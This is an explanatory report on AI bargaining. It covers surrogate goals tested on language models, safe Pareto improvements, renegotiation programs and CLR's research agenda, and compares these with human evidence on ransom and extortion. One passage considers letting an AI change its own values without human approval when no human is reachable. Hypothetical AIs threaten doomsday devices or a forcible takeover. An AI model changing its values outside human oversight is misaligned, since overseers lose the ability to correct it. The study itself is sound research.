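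The researchers measured the squared difference between the rates at which a model gave in to the two kinds of threat. Even if a model gives in half the time to both kinds, chance will usually produce some difference between the measured rates. With 20 answers for each kind, the squared difference will average 0.025, as if the rates differed by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so some results are slightly negative.

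Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's. The comparison between the two best methods is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model often refused to do the rewriting step, giving valid responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

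Even small errors matter. If an agent refuses ordinary threats 30% of the time and surrogate threats 33% of the time, Alice will prefer the button if burning costs her more than about $364. The squared difference between those two rates is only about 0.001.

Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for side effects. The two better methods, fine-tuning and the three-step method, barely changed responses to ordinary threats and did not generally make models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The single prompt changed responses to ordinary threats considerably and had inconsistent effects on how often models gave in to pointless ones.

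Another 1,216 scenarios tested whether the models would try to stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with cash inside. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The single prompt changed them by just over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't, which the researchers thought would usually be unacceptable.

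On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the two better methods had little or no effect. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't hurt GPT-4. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

### What the experiment leaves open

This experiment tested whether a target can react to two threats in the same way, and the results suggest that this is feasible. Nobody played Alice, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate and switch to it. It also didn't test whether the people who deploy such agents would make them bolder. The researchers suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

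The results are also limited as evidence of how models behave without such prompts, because the researchers had to instruct the models to give in to some threats and ignore others before there was a pattern worth copying. If a developer's model refuses every threat, a surrogate goal adds nothing to its behaviour, and if it gives in to pointless threats, threateners can already exploit it without a surrogate goal. Newer models can probably follow a long prompt or rewrite a threat more reliably, but they may also be quicker to notice that burning money does no harm.

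Real threats are also more complicated than those in the experiment, where each surrogate threat had one obvious counterpart and the target could only give in or refuse. A business owner facing a smear campaign could also respond with advertisements, and it isn't clear what the matching response would be if the other side only burned its own money. A real threat might involve a third party whom the surrogate threat doesn't affect. In such cases, the designers would first have to decide what reacting "in the same way" means.

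## Safe Pareto improvements: the same demands with less damage

A surrogate goal leaves Bob's agent as likely to give in to a threat as before, but if the agent refuses, carrying out the threat doesn't harm Bob. It is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Other SPIs apply to bargaining between equals, where both sides may have committed to incompatible demands.

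In the demand game, two AIs each demand 40 or 60 out of 100 units, and if both demand 60, they fight and lose 100 each. Both would do better splitting the units equally than fighting, but an AI that expects the other to give way would turn down 50 because it expects to get 60. Suppose they agree only that if both demand 60, each will take 40 instead of fighting. Neither can lose from this agreement, because it only changes what happens when they would have fought.

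DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI in these terms. Let *p* be the combination of strategies the agents would have used, and let *f*(*p*) be the combination they use after the change. Then *f* is an SPI if

*u*<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) for every agent *i* and every possible *p*,

where *u*<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s payoff, and if at least one agent does strictly better for some *p*. The words "every possible *p*" are what make the improvement safe. An equal split fails this test, because some agents would have got 60.

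The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sees two main advantages in SPIs: agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and the best-known SPIs don't make anyone easier to exploit, because they leave everyone's demands unchanged. The drawback, which surrogate goals share, is that extortionate demands are left unchanged too.

### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or leave it to the other, and each can send either an army or only its leader. If two leaders demand the desert, no war follows. But a country that sends an army can invade one that sends only its leader, and the invasion is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. Each country therefore does better by sending an army, whatever the other does.

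The countries leave the decision to expert delegates whom they trust, but they can't say how likely each outcome is. The game resembles Chicken, and no generally accepted method predicts which equilibrium the players will choose.

The SPI is to tell both delegates to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The countries could pay their delegates accordingly. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first:

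| What the delegates choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates act on under the SPI | Real payoffs under the SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Each country gets 0.75 on average with armies and 1 under the SPI. If each delegate is sure that the other will yield, both demand the desert every time, and each country gets 1 under the SPI instead of −3 with armies. The countries gain in both cases, without having to know how their delegates think.

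Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army while the other sent only a leader. For example, Aliceland could tell its delegate to follow the SPI if Bobbesia has given matching instructions, and to demand the desert with an army if it hasn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any SPI can be a Nash equilibrium between such instructions, as long as each country would have received at least as much in the original game as it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff.

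### How the delegates have to play

The argument works only if the delegates play the new game as they would have played the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this from two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. This lets us ignore the unarmed options in the original game. The second is that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by renaming the options and, for each player, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

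These assumptions don't require the delegates to be wise. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine delegates who play every game by crossing out the bad options, finding the matching game in a book and doing what the book recommends. These delegates satisfy both assumptions even if the book gives terrible advice.

The first assumption is harder to defend if the delegates can make binding commitments of their own or will meet again. This is a problem for AIs, because the countries have to be able to bind their delegates while the delegates can't bind themselves any further. The second assumption can fail if the names of the options matter. People often coordinate on whatever stands out, and "send the army" may stand out more than "send the leader". Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if such context affects play, it belongs in the description of the game. But the wording may well affect how a language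 model plays, and the fact that the new conflict is harmless may affect it too.

An SPI can also leave large gains unused. In another of their examples, the delegates end up half the time at an outcome worth 4 to one player and 0 to the other, and half the time at the reverse, so each player averages 2. A different outcome would give both players 3 every time, but no SPI can use it, because whoever would have got 4 would be worse off.

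### When only one side can change its instructions

Sometimes one player can produce an SPI alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and work on one of two projects. The first robot's owner prefers project 2 and the second robot's owner prefers project 1, but both owners do better if the robots choose the same one. The first robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both robots down.

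The first owner can forbid her robot to steal but have it value the project choices as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. If both robots would have worked on project 1, the owners now get 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4. If both would have worked on project 2, the owners get 5 and 3 instead of 4 and 2. Both owners also gain if the robots choose different projects.

But if only the first owner can commit, she could commit her robot to project 2. The other robot's best reply would be to join it, and she would always get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may already be committed to resisting such tricks, perhaps by its sense of fairness or its reputation. An agent known for refusing coercion could still accept an SPI, since it wouldn't make the agent worse off.

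### Improvements with real stakes

In the desert example, the delegates act on payoffs that differ from the countries' real ones. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards, including "token games", which need no false payoffs. In a token game, each player promises to take a particular real action for each combination of meaningless tokens, and then the players choose their tokens.

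Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to this method. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving is always better. But 8 is more than the two can get in total any other way, so they can both gain by agreeing to use it and sharing the proceeds:

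| Tokens | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players have promised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery decides whether both dare or both swerve |

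Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game is isomorphic to Chicken and no outcome is worse for either player. The real stakes keep their proportions, so the players have no more reason to be bold than before. Vojtech Kovařík had worried that surrogate goals might give them more. But some damage has to remain. When both players choose the daring token, the lottery makes them crash five times in twelve.

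This method can't help Alice and Bob, though. Their gains and losses add up to zero both when Bob pays and when Alice makes no threat, so moving money around can't make them both better off, and the payoffs in those two outcomes have to stay the same. If two different payoffs are fixed for each player, multiplying and adding can't change the others, so an executed threat stays as bad as it was.

An outsider could help them solve this problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players sell a contract whose value depends on the outcome of the token game. Alice and Bob could promise that nobody will ever press the button, and that if Bob refuses a threat, he will give the outsider $10,000 and Alice will give $500. An outsider who thought there was a 30% chance of a refused threat would pay up to $3,150 in advance. Alice and Bob would face the same stakes as before, but they could share the advance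 and nothing would be destroyed. The outsider would want protection against Alice and Bob taking the money and secretly agreeing to avoid a refusal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such SPIs exist in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

They also let players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, which surprisingly makes a few more SPIs possible. In randomly generated games, the three additions produced SPIs substantially more often and with larger gains than earlier methods, and payments helped most.

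Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete when the only tools are restricting the delegates' options and changing their payoffs, so no known method is fast for all large games. Token games make the search much easier. Their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), considers someone who picks the game that others will play and may want to favour one player rather than improve things for everyone.

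### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's programs can build an SPI into those programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose renegotiation programs, each of which combines an ordinary bargaining program, a check on what happens when the two ordinary programs meet, and a fallback. If the result would be wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same fallback, they use it. Otherwise they follow their ordinary programs.

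CLR gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. The first demands that its values get a 50% share, whatever happens. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. These demands can't both be met, so the device goes off.

Now each AI adds a clause to its program proposing that, if the other program also renegotiates and their demands clash, both try to take over by force without doomsday devices. The first AI still demands 50% and the second 80%, so they still fail to agree, but the world survives. A simulated war would waste less than a real fight, but the fallback only has to be better for both AIs than the doomsday device.

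The clause doesn't weaken the second AI's bargaining position, because the first AI's program demands 50% whether or not the other program has a fallback. The second AI can check this by reading the first AI's program. If the first AI responded to the clause by demanding more, the second AI would be giving up its best leverage.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show why an agent would want such a clause. Suppose Alice adds one to her program. If Bob's program has no clause, or proposes a different fallback, her program does what it would have done anyway. If Bob's program proposes the same fallback, both do better. So adding the clause can't leave her worse off, as long as she is certain that Bob's program won't treat her worse just for being willing to renegotiate. The proof also assumes that an agent who expects to do equally well with and without a clause will include it.

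### When agents prefer different improvements

The agents still have to propose the same fallback, and they may want different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the two leaders could also clash in a way that ends with Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert. Aliceland would prefer to replace war with this outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the original SPI. If each insists on its own choice, they face a bargaining problem again.

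They suggest that a country accept whichever SPI the other demands, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. In a dispute like this one, any such SPI prevents the war, so even the more accommodating side gains a lot. Two accommodating countries would still need a rule for choosing an SPI, but that should be a smaller problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program announce a *set* of fallbacks that it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. In the scheduling example from the discussion of commitment races, Alice and Bob each insist on their favourite slot, so they don't meet. Alice could make a meeting possible without giving up the chance of her favourite slot by having her program accept either that slot or the third one, which is worth 1 to each of them.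 If Bob's program accepts only his favourite or the third slot, they meet in the third. If it also accepts Alice's favourite, they meet then, and she gets 3.

The sets also have to depend on the other program. Otherwise, a modest fallback Alice added to avoid a clash with one opponent might displace a deal she would have preferred with another. The two sides need the same rule for picking from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over it, because Alice could get any advantage one rule would give her under another rule by changing her set. Macé and colleagues discuss this approach further in the post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

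### No worse than giving in

The main result of this work is a guaranteed minimum for each agent, set by the outcome that is worst for it among those that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent always does at least as well in expectation by choosing a program that can fall back to this minimum. If both agents choose such programs, neither ends up below its minimum. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this means no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

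Applied to the examples so far, the guarantee looks like this:

| Situation | Result of a clash | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 0 each | 1 each |
| The demand game | −100 each | 40 each |
| Chicken over $1,000 | −$4,500 each | $0 each |
| Alice can demand only $1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice $0, Bob −$1,000 |
| Alice can demand everything Bob has | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice $0, Bob −$10,000 |

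The last row shows how weak the guarantee can be. If full concession would cost Bob all his money, a promise that he will do no worse than that doesn't help him. It would help if Bob were altruistic and Alice had threatened something he considers worse than losing everything.

Agents can safely offer this minimum because it doesn't reward stubbornness much. Suppose one AI in the demand game knows that the other will demand 60. If a clash led to an equal split, the first AI could get 50 by also demanding 60, but only 40 by giving way, so it would choose to clash. If a clash gives each of them 40, the first AI gains nothing by clashing. The idea is similar to Yudkowsky's rule that nobody should profit from claiming an unfair share. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that nothing better can be guaranteed in general, because agents with certain beliefs will fail to improve on the minimum even if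 they can renegotiate repeatedly.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each agent knows everyone's payoffs and can read the others' programs exactly. The agents choose their programs at the same time, so none can influence another by committing first. Each is certain that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or respond to the extra fallbacks by withdrawing options they would otherwise have accepted.

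CLR defends the belief that others won't punish renegotiation. If Alice offers a fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it, an opponent who bargains harder loses the fallback, and with it the reason to bargain harder. But an opponent might not look that closely and might demand more of anyone who uses SPIs, perhaps because it fears that studying others in detail would let them exploit it. CLR also says that the published program needs a repair, because it offers the minimum unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The repair looks straightforward, but CLR hasn't yet confirmed that it works.

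The assumption that both agents choose at the same time may matter less. CLR reports that in unpublished work the core argument didn't seem to need it, though CLR wants to check this more carefully. If Alice goes first and Bob watches, he could also learn something about her from her willingness to renegotiate, such as how much she fears a conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave that case open.

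### Whether a safety net raises demands

Suppose an AI in the demand game thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will demand 60. Without a fallback, demanding 60 would bring it only 12 on average, so it demands 40. With a fallback that gives each AI 40 after a clash, demanding 60 brings it 54 on average, so it demands 60. The fallback leaves each program's demands the same but changes which program the AI wants to use. If the other AI also demands 60 and turns out to have no renegotiation clause, they fight, and each loses 100.

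An agent that foresees this may refuse to take part in an SPI unless it knows that doing so won't lead others to demand more. CLR describes two conditions that could reassure it:

- **Participation independence.** The agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** The agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had *known* beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

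The AI in the example can satisfy the first condition while violating the second. Its program demands 60 from everyone, whether or not they have a renegotiation clause. But if it had known the other AI had no clause, it would have chosen a program that demands 40.

Participation independence is enough to make joining worthwhile once the other side has chosen its demand. If you face a demand for 60 whether or not you join, you are better off with a fallback than without one. DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs satisfy this condition automatically, because each agent chooses its demands without seeing the other's program.

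The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled, though some researchers think it is important. In the example, the other AI would have faced a demand for only 40 if nobody had invented SPIs, so it has good reason to resent the invention. The condition also protects the SPI's user. If others turn out not to use SPIs, the user's demands are no higher than they would have been without SPIs, so its attempt to make conflict safer hasn't made conflict more likely.

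Kovařík pointed out that developers who expect conflict to be harmless have less reason to avoid it, so foreknowledge independence could be very demanding in practice. Developers could leave more bargaining decisions to an AI that already has a surrogate goal. CLR wants to find out which decisions have to wait and whether the stronger condition is necessary.

Both conditions are about what an agent *would* have done. DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs can check this by reading each other's code. If Bob hands all his bargaining to an AI with a surrogate goal, perhaps Alice only has to verify that the AI has that goal.

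### Why compare with the default?

CLR's agenda summarises a gap that Oesterheld has pointed out in the justification for SPIs. An SPI may be better for everyone than a particular default, but an agent might have a third option it prefers to both.

In the desert example, the SPI is better for Aliceland than letting its delegate play the original game. But Aliceland could also order its delegate to demand the desert with an army whatever happens. If Bobbesia saw this order and backed down, Aliceland would get 2 every time, compared with an average of 1 under the SPI in the mixed equilibrium. Aliceland has no reason to reject this plan just because the SPI is better than the original game.

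Bobbesia can give a reason by demanding the desert with an army unless Aliceland's instructions match its own. The plan would then leave Aliceland with −3. But this only makes the SPI one equilibrium among many, and Aliceland may not expect Bobbesia to choose it.

One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves on *any* program an agent might choose, so that there is no special default. Renegotiation is meant to do this. Aliceland could add a fallback to its aggressive plan and, if the assumptions about beliefs hold, expect to do at least as well as with the plan alone. Oesterheld has also discussed splitting the decision in two, so that an agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then decides which other commitments to make, however aggressive. This may answer the objection for agents that keep the two decisions separate, but a clever agent could look ahead and consider them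 together.

### How the option could disappear

CLR expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. An early AI might bind its successors to demand 80% and punish any refusal, without adding a fallback. The successors may then be unable to use SPIs even though they understand them. An AI or its developers could also remove other agents' reasons to take part in an SPI, for example by making demands that clearly depend on having a safety net.

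Sensible safety rules could have the same effect. CLR imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal, and the AI would be stuck with its original values in any later conflict. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic if the developers don't trust the AI's judgement, because the AI would have to decide whether humans were unreachable and whether the new goal really was a surrogate.

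The right timing is also uncertain. Agents should avoid hasty commitments that leave no room for a fallback, but waiting too long could be a mistake if going second makes it harder to get others to agree to an SPI. Surrogate goals may also need early attention if they work only when adopted first.

### Tests and advice for AI companies

In its 2026 agenda, CLR aims to keep SPIs available as an option. It plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. It also wants to catch models that reject SPIs because of muddled reasoning about other agents' incentives, are overconfident about disputed questions, or make high-stakes decisions without first looking into SPIs.

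The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. Later tests may use more elaborate settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for keeping their armies small. CLR will also test whether models do better when simply given good explanations of SPIs. It plans to share the results with safety teams at AI companies.

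CLR expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and isn't sure how much findings about today's models will apply to later ones. It also worries that training against such failures could backfire, for instance by making AIs put off commitments that would have supported an SPI, so it is concentrating on plain mistakes and leaving models' general bargaining style alone.

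The advice to companies will include precautions that take little effort, such as adding good material about SPIs to training data and checking whether new rules could rule SPIs out. CLR plans to illustrate SPIs with historical precedents, including single combat in place of a battle and "counting coup", in which warriors of the North American Plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It will also have to discuss how these precedents differ from the AI case, since an army whose champion lost could still go back on its word and fight.

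CLR also wants AIs to do more of the research. So far it has found that they help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. It is building a benchmark to learn which tasks it can safely hand over, including finding errors in theoretical claims and telling serious objections from superficial ones. It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, partly because training models on it might improve their general conceptual reasoning, which could also be used for harm.

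## Does refusing threats deter them? Evidence from human extortion

SPIs can make a clash less destructive, but they leave extortion just as profitable. A known policy of refusal is meant to make extortion unprofitable, so that people stop making threats. If they don't stop, the policy only leads them to carry out more of their threats. Clifton's 2020 agenda suggested studying human cases such as hostage-taking and ransomware, although Clifton was unsure how much we could learn from them about AI systems.

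Whether a policy of refusal is worthwhile depends on how many threats it prevents. Bob loses ten times as much by refusing Alice as by paying her, so the policy leaves him better off only if it prevents more than nine in ten of the threats he would otherwise face.

### Hostage-taking

According to The Times of Israel, the United States adopted its policy of refusing terrorists' demands after the Palestinian group Black September kidnapped and murdered two American diplomats in Sudan in 1973. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* explains that supporters of the policy argue that ransoms would finance terrorist groups and give them a reason to kidnap Americans. Some other governments pay, so researchers can compare the two approaches.

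Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and statistically modeled how the rate of kidnapping changes over time. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

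These effects are large, but they fall well short of nine in ten. If giving in leads to 87% more kidnappings, refusing prevents about 47% of those a country would otherwise face; if it leads to 26% more, refusing prevents about 21%. Even on the highest estimate, refusing is worthwhile only if the loss from each kidnapping is less than about 1.9 times what it would be if the country gave in. This calculation is rough, and the loss from giving in has to include any harm the ransom funds, which can far exceed the ransom itself if the money pays for an attack that kills other people.

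Other researchers doubt that refusal deters kidnappers at all. RAND, an American research institute, looked at 45 years of kidnappings and reports that earlier and more recent research, except for one study, gives little support to the idea that the American policy works. New America found no clear evidence that terrorists target Americans less often because of the policy. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2015 opinion piece, claims there is no evidence that terrorists consider a government's ransom policy when they choose their hostages.

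Both sides could be right. Suppose kidnappers take any foreigner they can catch and find out the hostage's nationality afterwards. Each ransom then encourages more kidnapping, but Americans are as likely to be taken as other foreigners. A country that refuses to pay shares the benefit of its policy with every other country, and its citizens are still at risk because other countries pay. Bob has the same problem if Alice can't tell him apart from those who pay.

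The effect of a ransom policy is also hard to separate from everything else that changed. The United States and Britain kept to their pledges more closely after September 2001, but they were also fighting some of the groups that took hostages. Brian Jenkins, an American terrorism expert quoted in The Times of Israel, thinks destroying those groups is the most effective way to reduce kidnapping. He calls the evidence for deterrence "meager and unconvincing", though he sees other sound reasons for states to refuse to pay. Governments also make secret exceptions to their policies, so a researcher may count a country that pays as one that refuses.

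The evidence is much clearer about people already taken hostage. New America finds strong evidence that a policy of refusal puts them at greater risk. In international hostage-takings between 1982 and 2005, fewer hostages were harmed when the authorities gave in at least partly. This may be partly because governments find it easier to make deals with kidnappers who mainly want money and would rather not kill anyone. Refusal probably still endangers hostages, though its effect on the number of kidnappings remains uncertain.

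Refusal also works poorly against a group that gains from carrying out its threats. Ransoms for Westerners were only a minor source of income for ISIS, and the group used killings as propaganda. Before ISIS beheaded the American journalist James Foley, a senior US official reportedly told his family that they would face prosecution if they paid a ransom.

A legal ban on payment can make refusal more credible, because people who would otherwise want to pay risk being punished for it. Britain has banned insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists, according to *Four Myths About Ransoms*. But a ban can deter kidnappers only if they know about it when they choose their victims. Otherwise, it mainly makes a hostage's release harder to arrange.

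An altruistic AI would be in a similar position to these governments, because others would suffer when it refused. Threateners might also doubt that it would keep refusing when lives were at stake. But an AI with readable code could perhaps prove in advance that it would refuse, which no government can do, and all its copies would share a reputation for refusing.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers and encrypt its data, steal it, or both. They then demand money to restore the data or keep it secret. Ransomware is a better test of whether refusal deters threats than political kidnapping is, because most gangs want only money and the share of victims who pay has fallen substantially.

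Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* draws on the cases of its subsidiary Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks. In those cases, 77% of victims paid in 2019 and 24% in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, also found a fall, most of it in a single year. The best official American source on the number of attacks is FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), which uses reports that banks and other financial firms must file with the US Treasury.

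| Year | Share who paid, Veeam | Share who paid, Chainalysis | US incidents, FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41% | 79% | 1,206 |
| 2023 | 37% | 72% | 1,512 |
| 2024 | 30% | 64% | 1,476 |
| 2025 | 24% | 29% | – |

The two companies' figures for 2024 differ widely, presumably because they count different victims. The fall has continued. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low for the second quarter of 2026. When attackers had only stolen data, 15% of victims paid.

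Total ransomware payments have fallen much less than the share of victims who pay. Chainalysis estimates that payments came to about $820 million in 2025, only 8% less than in 2024 (The Defiant, *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*). BeInCrypto reports that later revisions could raise the total to $900 million or more, which would erase the decline. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565, according to The Record.

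Attacks don't seem to have fallen either, though the evidence is ambiguous. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* calls the most active year on record. But gangs mostly publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so the number of names can rise just because more victims refuse. If gangs named only victims who hadn't paid, the drop in Chainalysis's payment rate would have nearly doubled the number of names with no change in attacks. A rise of 50% would then mean that attacks had fallen by about a quarter.

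In FinCEN's data, reported payments fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million, while incidents fell by only 2%. The drop in payments came after police operations against two of the largest gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, so refusal may not be the main cause. The data also miss many refusals, because financial firms mostly notice ransomware when someone pays. Only 176 of the 7,395 reports concerned victims who hadn't paid. The data are too incomplete to show exactly how the number of attacks has changed, but they show no sign of the collapse we would expect if refusing to pay were enough to deter attackers.

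### Why the attacks continue

Gangs can make up for refusals by demanding more from those who pay. At the start of 2019, according to Veeam, 85% of victims paid and the average payment was $12,762, so an attack brought in about $10,800 on average. In the last quarter of 2025, only 20% paid, but the average payment was $591,988, so an attack brought in about $118,000, eleven times as much. Attackers may have had to spend more on each attack to achieve this, but refusals hadn't made extortion worthless.

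The average payment rose again in the second quarter of 2026, to $1,880,612, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware attributes the rise to a few very large payments, particularly from law firms whose confidential records the Silent Ransom gang had threatened to release. Members of the gang walked into law offices posing as IT staff and stole files from the computers.

Attackers can also keep their costs so low that they need very few victims to pay. In 2023, the gang CL0P used a flaw in the file-transfer program GoAnywhere against more than 100 organisations, and close to 20% of them paid. Months later, it used a flaw in another program, MOVEit, against more than 2,000. Only about 2.5% paid, but that was still about 50 organisations, up from roughly 20. When one flaw gives a gang access to thousands of victims, each further threat costs it almost nothing, so deterrence requires almost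 everyone to refuse, as with Alice's $1 button.

Even universal refusal may not deter extortionists immediately. Veeam reports that no victims paid after the CL0P gang's 2024 attack on users of Cleo's software, but the gang went on to attack users of Oracle's business software. It may have thought that victims would pay if the stolen data were more sensitive.

Victims' refusal to pay has changed which threats gangs make. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap attacks on many medium-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on bigger ones. The cheap attacks usually come with smaller demands, and more of the victims pay. Other attackers quietly tamper with a company's backups and wait until the good copies have expired before they strike. Veeam also describes gangs that pressure a victim by contacting its customers,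 and expects more gangs to return to encryption as data theft becomes less profitable.

### Why victims refuse

Many victims refuse because refusing does them less harm than it used to, or because they gain little by paying, rather than to deter future extortion. Companies with working backups can restore their own data, and Veeam attributes two thirds of decisions to pay to backups being unavailable when the victim needed them. Victims of data theft gain less by paying, because they get only a promise that the data won't be leaked. Veeam also reports that, by late 2025, the two gangs gaining market share were the ones that still put encryption first.

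The promise to delete stolen data has proved unreliable. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the gang had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, although victims had paid it to do so. In June 2026, attackers stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have kept samples of the data and the names of the victims. Coveware thinks such outcomes are more common than advisers tell their clients.

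Paying can also show attackers that a victim is worth attacking again. The Record reports that victims who pay are more likely to suffer another attack, and in a survey cited by Veeam, 69% of those who had paid said attackers had hit them more than once. This fits the argument that giving in encourages threats, but organisations with weak security are probably both more likely to pay and easier to break into again.

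Comparisons between individual victims are even less reliable. Two casino companies suffered ransomware attacks within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million. The refusal doesn't explain the whole difference in losses, because the attackers had stolen different data and disrupted different systems, but executives still cite the comparison as a reason to pay.

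AI extortionists could have the same advantages as CL0P, because one system could run thousands of copies and threaten a different target with each. But thousands of targets might also rely on copies of the same AI system, and they could then refuse together, whereas the organisations that MOVEit exposed each decided separately whether to pay. That would make it much easier to achieve the near-universal refusal needed to deter threats that take little effort to make.

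Readable code would also help extortionists by letting them prove that they had deleted their only copy of the data, which would remove one of victims' main reasons for not paying. An altruistic target also can't protect itself with backups, because nothing can undo suffering that has already happened.

### Threats between states

States are a closer match for a world with a few powerful AIs that know each other and interact repeatedly. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it didn't. It excludes deterrent threats. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41%.

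In Sechser's dataset of threats between states, targets refused 59% of the time if we count partial compliance as refusal, but states still made about 2.5 threats a year. This doesn't show that refusal fails to deter, because the dataset leaves out threats that a state's reputation prevented, and the states that received threats may have been the ones that looked likely to give in. The dataset also includes threats from leaders who may have wanted the target to refuse as an excuse to fight.

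More powerful states didn't succeed more often. Those that spent more on their armed forces than the target did succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that spent less. States with nuclear weapons succeeded against six of 33 targets without them, or 18%, while the success rate in all other cases was 46%. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful state hurts the target's reputation more, which gives the target more reason to stand firm. But the nuclear figures are weak evidence about nuclear threats themselves, since only one of the six successes plausibly involved the possible use of nuclear weapons.

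Signs of resolve seem to matter more than power. Threats succeeded half the time when the threatening state moved troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, and one time in eight when it didn't. These are simple comparisons, and a state may mobilise mainly when it already cares a lot about the outcome. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, questions the standard theories about both costly signals and reputation.

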